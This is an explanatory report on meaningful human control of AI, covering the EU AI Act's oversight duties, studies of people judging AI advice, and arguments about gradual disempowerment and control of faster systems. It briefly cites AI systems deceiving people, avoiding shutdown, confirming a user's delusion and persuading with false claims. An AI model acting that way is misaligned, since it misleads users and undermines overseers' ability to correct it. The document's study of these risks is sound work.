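Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for acting, and would have acted differently if those had been different. A program that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed to do this. It relied on the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An epidemic system might similarly learn to close schools whenever many pupils are absent. It would look reliable during an outbreak, but would also close schools when a bus strike kept pupils at home.

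Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold that person responsible for its effects. The condition is not met if two people each understand only one of these things. Suppose the engineers know that the epidemic system was never tested on a new virus, but think the minister is responsible for its use. The minister accepts responsibility but believes the system can handle any disease. Nobody is then in a position to prevent the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

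On this account, people can have control without approving each action. A parliament that set clear goals for a system it understood could have meaningful control, while an official who signed 24,000 orders a day would not. Governments can also make control easier by limiting where a system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. A ministry could likewise let its system act alone during seasonal flu but require approval for any unfamiliar disease.

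Their conditions are weaker than they may sound. They accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad aims, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track, as long as those people are relevant to the situation. An epidemic system that followed its developer's priorities could meet both conditions if the developer's reasons counted as the relevant ones, even though the voters and their parliament controlled nothing. For the public to keep its decisions, the conditions would also have to require that the system track the public's reasons.

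Tracing also becomes harder as systems improve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require somebody to understand a system's abilities and likely effects, but not to follow every calculation, which a minister couldn't do with a system that outperforms her best scientists. They doubt that military commanders can meet this requirement for autonomous weapons under present conditions, and a general system with many more uses would be even harder to understand.

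### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has made human oversight a legal duty for what its AI Act calls high-risk systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
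- interpret that output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it in any particular case
- stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

These duties vary with the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so most high-risk systems don't need a person to approve each action. A veto or a stop button may be enough. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

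Adding a second reviewer can catch more errors, but it can also lead to more correct answers being rejected. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 identifications are wrong, and that each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the correct ones. Two reviewers would together catch 7.5 errors on average, compared with five for one reviewer, but would reject about 39 correct identifications instead of 20. That may be worthwhile if a false match could put an innocent person in prison. The second reviewer helps less if they know the first one's answer and simply agree with it.

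The European Union has postponed Article 14 because the technical standards that companies need were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

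Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't change whether a system counts as high-risk, so a company can't escape the rules by adding a person to sign off. But Article 14 mainly ensures that people are able to step in. An overseer who could override the system but never did would still have the abilities it requires, even though the system would really be making the decisions.

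### Can anyone list the important decisions in advance?

Annex III is an attempt to list uses of AI that need special care, and setting a national budget isn't on it. The Commission can add new uses, subject to the same three-month veto. This makes sense, because lawmakers can't foresee every important decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody can describe the projects in advance either, so the contract specifies who will choose among them. Constitutions often work this way too. For example, they may require parliament to approve any declaration of war.

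How companies divide decisions offers some guidance on which ones people should keep. Aghion and Tirole note that headquarters usually keep long-term investments and decisions that affect the whole firm, and leave purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. A government could similarly reserve choices that are hard to reverse or affect many people, such as whether to close every school in the country.

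Many small choices could still add up to a large one. Suppose parliament must approve any transfer of more than 0.5% of the national budget, and an AI system manages everything below that. If the system moves 0.4% of the budget from hospitals to roads every month, it will have moved 4.8% in a year without parliament voting on any of it.

Small choices can add up to a large effect if they lean the same way. Suppose people make ten large decisions a year, each with an effect of 1,000 units, while machines make 365,000 small ones with an effect of 0.1 each. If the small effects point in random directions, they mostly cancel and leave a total of around 60 units, compared with 10,000 from the large decisions. If they all point the same way, they total 36,500 units, and people who made every large decision would control only about a fifth of the total effect. Thousands of copies of one AI system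 are likely to share the same leanings, whereas thousands of clerks have different habits and opinions, so some of their leanings cancel out.

Parliament could deal with the budget problem by limiting the total amount of money the system can move out of any department in a year. But it would have to know which totals to watch, because the system could stay within every department's limit while shifting money from rural areas to cities, or from the young to the old.

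In an epidemic, small choices can also influence the large ones that people keep. If the system sends fewer tests to one town, that town will report fewer cases. When the minister later decides which towns should get vaccines first, she may put that town near the bottom of the list because it reported fewer cases.

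## How well do people judge the advice of systems that outperform them?

A health minister who has the final say over an AI system for epidemics still needs to know when to overrule it. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement many times, usually by giving people a task and an AI system's answer, then letting them decide.

### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which would put a typical pair at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

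When people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, people working with it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so they could have matched the AI by accepting all its answers.

Two tasks from one research team show the difference.

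| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, then when only one of them was right, the pair would have chosen the right answer about 86% of the time for birds but only 60% for hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI on hotel reviews would have been right in 69% of those cases.

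In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options, as a minister does when she picks one of several plans. About a tenth of the results came from creative tasks such as writing. On those tasks, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

Nearly all of this research came before chatbots were common. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers collected 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and they call for larger independent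 audits.

### Doctors who see a better diagnosis

A trial in kidney medicine shows that people can lose part of the benefit of good advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Participants could list three diagnoses. Participants without AI listed the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for participants with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

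Doctors in the AI group gave their own answer before seeing GPT-5's. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected themselves in only 85 of these cases and rejected the correct advice in the other 93 (52%). The previous section's worked example assumed a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions.

Doctors changed only one of their 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after a bad suggestion from GPT-5. But the 69 may include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so this figure doesn't measure how often doctors resisted bad advice.

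Other trials also found that doctors with AI did worse than AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports another trial, in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on patient management decisions by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case.

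All these trials used written cases, which give the doctor an organized set of facts. In practice, patients leave things out, and a doctor who doubts a suggestion can order another test. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review that found language models beat clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic.

Doctors can also trust a machine too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell further, from 80% to 20%. Even the most experienced would often have done better without the bad advice.

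The best results come from a Swedish trial that changed how doctors and software divided the work. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI, in which software scored each scan and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so finding more cancers at screening did not mean missing others. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

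### Do people lose the skill to disagree?

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at noticing its mistakes. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of these unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

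Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients before and after differed in sex and sedation, and probably in other ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

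A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Inexperienced doctors did better while using AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

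The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Given the statistical uncertainty in the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. AI had also not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it much. A loss of skill is therefore possible, but the two studies don't establish it.

### More code than people can read

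Reviewers need time as well as skill. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

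The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra work went into approvals without comment.

The share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise. Human review may therefore have been less necessary than the company had assumed. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, including code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

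Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing when there is any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with some trace, a gap that disappeared after weighting by contributor. Comments on both kinds of change fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, so reviewers must be reading other code less closely too.

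Careful review of AI's code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### How long did people help computers at chess?

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and computers could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov later credited their win to their skill at managing the computers. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that in a 2014 freestyle tournament, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers alone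 won 42.

People may therefore have added something to computers' play for as long as 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, but the evidence is weak. There were few such tournaments, and entrants chose their own hardware. The 2014 totals mean little without the number of games each side played. Some teams also combined several programs, which may explain part of their advantage. A fair test would pit a team against a computer with the same programs and hardware.

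Chess programs have improved greatly since then, and no comparable tournament appears to have shown that people still help the best ones. Correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, can't show whether people still help because nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

### Advice in private life

Outside laboratories and tournaments, people mostly choose for themselves how much to rely on AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgement or lead users to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential". One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the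 rest from none to severe.

The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that people were spying on them. This occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe problems with moral judgement and action were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

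Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. They found signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that the user had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

The ratings are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating for a severe case would count as agreement. The study also provides little evidence about experts at work, since it covered one company's consumer product.

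Users rated these risky conversations more favorably than average. An official's satisfaction with an AI adviser may therefore be poor evidence that the advice is good. Companies also train models partly on what users prefer, which could make the problem worse.

### Advisers who are better at persuading

Even an official who tries to judge advice on its merits may find a bad argument convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved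 them 4.6 points more than that.

Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them still did worse than the AI. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

AI had a larger advantage at raising money. Participants received £1 and could give any of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

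People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense of whether the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. A minister would need about three hours to check all 37 claims at five minutes each, so she would probably check only a few.

AI's effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for a minister who signs an order the same afternoon. Unlike the participants, she also has staff, rivals and a professional reason to be sceptical. The AI in these experiments was following instructions to persuade, which an aligned adviser might not do. An honest adviser could still be mistaken, though, and its fluent arguments could make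 the mistake harder to spot.

### When is checking easier than solving?

People don't always need to match a system to check its work. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, since programs could check every step of an argument that no person had found in more than 160 years.

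Advice is easiest to check when it comes with evidence that someone can test separately. A minister can add up the costs of an AI system's plan to confirm that it stays within budget. If the advice includes a claim that no better plan exists, she can't confirm it without considering the alternatives, which is the work she wanted the system to do.

A person told that a hotel review is fake has nothing to test, so she has to judge the review herself and is no better at it than before. A doctor can partly check a suggested diagnosis, because she may recognise that a disease fits the symptoms even if she would never have thought of it. Participants in the kidney trial did this in nearly half the cases where GPT-5 corrected them.

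An epidemic forecast for next week is easy to judge a week later. Advice to close schools is much harder to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened if the schools had stayed open. Decisions about war or a constitution are harder still, since they happen rarely and people disagree about what would count as success.

### Aids to judgement

A second AI system could argue against the first. Researchers have tested such debates with questions about a story that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help judges. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate at greater length, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the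 time, compared with 60% without help.

In these tests, the story contained the answer, and debaters could quote from it. A dispute over closing schools has no such text, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that a judge could hear claims from both sides that she can't verify. Debate is therefore more promising for questions where each side can point to evidence the judge can check.

Another approach is to have the person and the AI give separate opinions and then show where they differ. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried this with 70 clinicians. Clinicians working with the AI scored 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians who used ordinary reference tools. Having clinicians give their opinion first had no clear advantage. The AI alone scored 90%, though the difference from the pairs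 could have been due to chance.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in the older experiments, but in their later collection explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The form of the explanation seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several forms on physicians reading scans. Their accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with a plain answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but either gain could have been due to chance.

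An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving hard mazes were less likely to follow an AI's wrong answer when the explanation made the mistake quick to see. A minister might ask her system to list the few measurements that would change its advice, so that her staff could check them.

Managers can test reviewers by slipping cases with known answers into their work. Airport security software already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Such tests matter more as systems improve, because reviewers may miss a much larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it was in half the images and 30% of the time when it was in one in a hundred.

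Planting errors gives reviewers more mistakes to find and shows how many each reviewer catches, but measuring that catch rate takes time. If a reviewer handles 48 decisions a day and one in a hundred is a planted error, she will need about 104 working days to see 50 of them. Even then, a measured catch rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and they can't include kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of.

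Working without AI may preserve the skills that reviewers need. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish school students practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The study shows how AI can stop people from learning a skill, but it is weaker evidence about experts who already have the skill.

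Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off some of the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well but had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what had gone wrong. Practice should therefore include the mental tasks that are usually automated.

Practising without AI on real cases leads to worse results in some of them. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If doctors worked unaided one day in ten, the share of all their examinations in which they found adenomas would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid these misses, and a ministry could rehearse with data from past epidemics. But officials may remember how those epidemics ended, and a new virus may behave differently.

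## Would competition take decisions away from people even if AI systems are aligned?

Careful human review takes staff, time and practice. A company that does it may lose customers to a rival that lets its AI systems decide, and governments face similar pressure from other countries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such pressures could leave people with almost no influence over society, even if every AI system did what its users asked.

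### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But the researchers think institutions serve people mainly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, whose wages let them buy what companies sell. In the United States, pay makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Ideas spread only if people repeat them, so beliefs that ruin their followers tend to die out.

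The next premise is that AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. An AI system that could do nearly all mental work could also do the new jobs. A strike would then achieve little, and a government could keep order with machines that never refuse a command.

Competition explains why people would let AI take over decisions. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other requires human approval and grows by 5%. After 50 years the first firm is about ten times as large as the second, so most of their combined business happens without human approval, even though nobody forced the second firm to change.

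This example assumes that delegation never leads to expensive mistakes. The faster firm takes about 15 years to become twice the size of the other, so losing half its size to a disaster every 15 years would erase its lead. The premise about competition therefore depends on how reliable AI systems become and how fast they work.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one part of society, they lose it in others as a result. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to sway governments and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, even if no AI system seeks power, and weaker public resistance would let them replace more people.

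### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a government raises £1,000 billion a year in tax, £800 billion from people's wages and spending and £200 billion from companies. If a tenth of the population stopped working and spending in protest, the government would lose about £80 billion, or 8% of its revenue. Now suppose AI does most of the work, so people pay only £100 billion and AI companies pay £900 billion. The same protest would cost the government 1% of its revenue. But if the largest AI company paid £300 billion, it could threaten to take away 30% by moving abroad. Although voters would still elect ministers, those ministers would have a new reason to listen to that company first.

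The government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone a monthly income to replace lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would also give the state economic power over people, who used to have such power over it. Suppose the largest company then asked ministers to scrap a rule that officials must approve certain AI decisions. It could advertise the benefits, and many voters might agree because its taxes fund their income. People's loss of economic power would then have led to a loss of cultural influence, and then of political power.

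Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The evidence from those countries is disputed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that relying more on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. AI might still reduce citizens' influence more than oil does, since even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

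### Too fast for its own overseer

Anthony Aguirre, whose proposal to build only tools appeared earlier, doubts that people could control superintelligent agents at all. His essay *Control Inversion* compares people to a chief executive whose fast-growing company runs fifty times faster than she does, so a year of her staff's work feels to her like about seven days. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, retells the story. The staff mean well, but they have to work around her to get anything done. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At 365 times human speed, a year of the systems' work would feel to people like a day.

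Aguirre gives three arguments, and they don't all apply to aligned systems. The first is that control is a contest, which people would lose to a faster and better strategist. This argument applies only if the system resists, and so does his evidence that existing systems sometimes deceive people or avoid being shut down. The second is that differences in speed and complexity between people and AI would make control impossible or meaningless even if the system were perfectly aligned. The third concerns the conditions in which companies build AI, some of which, such as races and pressure to delegate, would affect aligned systems too. He also worries that systems could spread by themselves, but an obedient system would do so only if somebody let it.

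He lists five things people need for meaningful control. The table applies them to a system that is obedient but much faster than its overseers.

| What people must be able to do | With an obedient, much faster system |
|---|---|
| Understand what it is doing | Mostly lost, since they would depend on its summaries |
| Change its goals | Kept, though they may not foresee the results |
| Set limits on its behaviour | Kept for any limit they can state clearly |
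| Override its decisions | Kept for decisions they notice in time |
| Shut it down | Kept, unless they can no longer manage without it |

Obedience therefore preserves much more control than Aguirre's conclusion implies. A chief executive whose staff obey her can tell them to stop and wait for her answer. The only loss is speed, so the strength of Aguirre's second argument depends on the competitive pressure described in his third.

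Slow institutions sometimes control fast machines. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give this example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The rules work without anyone understanding every trade, and they don't put careful traders at a disadvantage, because everybody in the market has to stop. But the regulators needed to see a crash to know which rule to write, and they had authority over the whole market.

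### Would aligned systems warn people?

If people were losing their influence, an aligned AI system should tell them. It could explain where a policy was leading and propose an agreement that left everyone better off. It might also make agreements easier to keep, for instance by checking a rival's records without revealing its trade secrets. People in earlier centuries didn't have this help when machines changed their economies.

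Whether a warning is enough depends on the incentives. Suppose two firms each earn 3 if both keep human approval and 2 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that firm earns 4 and the other earns 1. An honest adviser would have to tell each firm that dropping approval pays better whatever the other firm does. Both firms would follow this advice, and each would earn 2 instead of 3. The adviser could also tell them that a binding agreement to keep approval would earn each firm 3, but somebody would have to enforce it.

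Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't think aligning each system with its user is enough. They expect that people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because the companies and governments that benefit would influence the debate. Yet they also propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. In the example, such delegates would help if firms could sign an agreement that a court would enforce, but would help much less between countries that have no common court.

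An aligned system also has to know what people would object to. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to align humans with their interests. Ants could not have understood many of the options open to humans, so they could not have said in advance which ones they wanted. A superintelligence might likewise have options that people never considered. This problem is serious for a system far more intelligent than any person, but much less so for systems near the human level. For example, anyone can understand a warning that officials now read only one order in a hundred.

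### Owners and voters

People would also keep their legal rights. Shareholders can receive dividends and vote on a company's board without working there, and citizens can vote without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet many democratic governments protect their incomes because so many of them vote. This is good evidence that votes give people some influence even when their labor isn't needed.

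But pensioners benefit from the support of working people who expect to grow old, and people still count votes and carry out the results. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when hardly any citizen is economically or militarily useful. Kulveit and colleagues think a government would then have less to lose by restricting those rights, although aligned systems that obeyed the constitution might refuse to help.

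Beren Millidge points out that English landowners lost power to industrialists during the Industrial Revolution despite their strong starting position. Modern shareholders are better protected because a fund can hold a small part of every large company, including the ones that replace the others. Ownership could therefore keep many people rich, but it would do less to keep them in charge, since shareholders who approve plans they can't understand have only formal authority. It would also do little for people who own nothing, and a small group of owners might try to seize power.

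### Matching a rival's strategy

A more general reply comes from a proof about games that mathematicians call strategy-stealing. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the method herself, as though she had gone second. Her extra mark could only help, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

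In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) assumes that people with aligned AI and similar resources could match any plan an unaligned AI might use to gain lasting influence with a comparable plan of their own. People who began with 99% of the world's resources could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence. If he is right, competition does not have to make people poorer or weaker, because they can tell their own systems to compete as hard as anyone else's.

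This is a strong reply to the claim that people would lose their resources, but a weaker reply to the claim that they would lose decisions, because a rival's best strategy may be to stop asking people for approval. A company that copied this strategy would keep its market share, but its managers would approve as few decisions as the rival's. Christiano is concerned with *flexible* influence, which people can decide how to use later. An investor who lets a fund manager choose her shares has this kind of influence, since she can still decide how to spend the money. People might similarly delegate the competition to AI systems and still choose its purpose, provided they kept the ability to make that choice.

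The assumption can also fail when the players want different things. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* describes a game between two players, A and B. Each gets 3 points for winning. A gets 2 points if B wins, but B gets nothing if A wins. A can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose everything. If A passes, B has the same options, with the button giving B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

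B would press the button, because that is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.5 for passing. A therefore has three choices:

- press, worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- pass and let B press, worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- surrender, worth 2.

Both players have the same button and A moves first, but A does best by surrendering because A loses more from a disaster than from a defeat. A country that refused to risk an accidental war might likewise yield to one that let machines control its weapons. But these results depend on the numbers. If a win by B were worth only 1 point to A, A would press the button.

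### Is adoption too slow for this to happen?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control without drastic policies. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the slow changes organisations must make to benefit from those products. Factories, for example, gained little when owners simply replaced steam engines with electric motors. Redesigning the buildings and the work around electricity took about 40 years.

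They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are serious. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give organisations a commercial reason to keep control, which the example of the two competing firms left out.

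They predict that people will spend a growing share of their working time directing and checking AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares these workers to crane operators, who decide where the load goes while the machine lifts it. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. AI speeds up the writing, which was perhaps a third of the work, and the other two parts may be growing. His group also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he says, an AI agent can be general, automated or used where the stakes are high, but only two of these at once.

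This is good evidence that companies can't yet hand over every important decision. But the argument is that people would lose influence gradually, so slow change doesn't refute it. If the loss took 40 years instead of ten, people would have longer to respond, but they would still have to respond. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies such as cranes, which can't learn to choose the building site.

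Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and say they don't know what would come after it. Narayanan adds that his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that build ever better AI systems, though he doubts that even this would suddenly put everybody out of work. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with the later period, when AI can also do the directing and checking, so both groups could be right about different decades.

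They also agree about one danger. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a person must approve every action, she will either approve them without scrutiny or lose to a less safe competitor. They prefer controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, but these leave many individual decisions to machines. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. AI could therefore be a normal technology in his sense even if company leaders decided very little.

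Competition between countries could weaken the factors that usually slow AI adoption. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an interviewer asked whether competition with China might override these factors, and Narayanan agreed that this was something to worry about.

### Slowing down together

If competition causes the problem, competitors could agree to limit it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more income a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. And if only some countries adopt the rules, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

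AI companies tried to slow themselves down in 2026, despite an early move in the other direction. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments.

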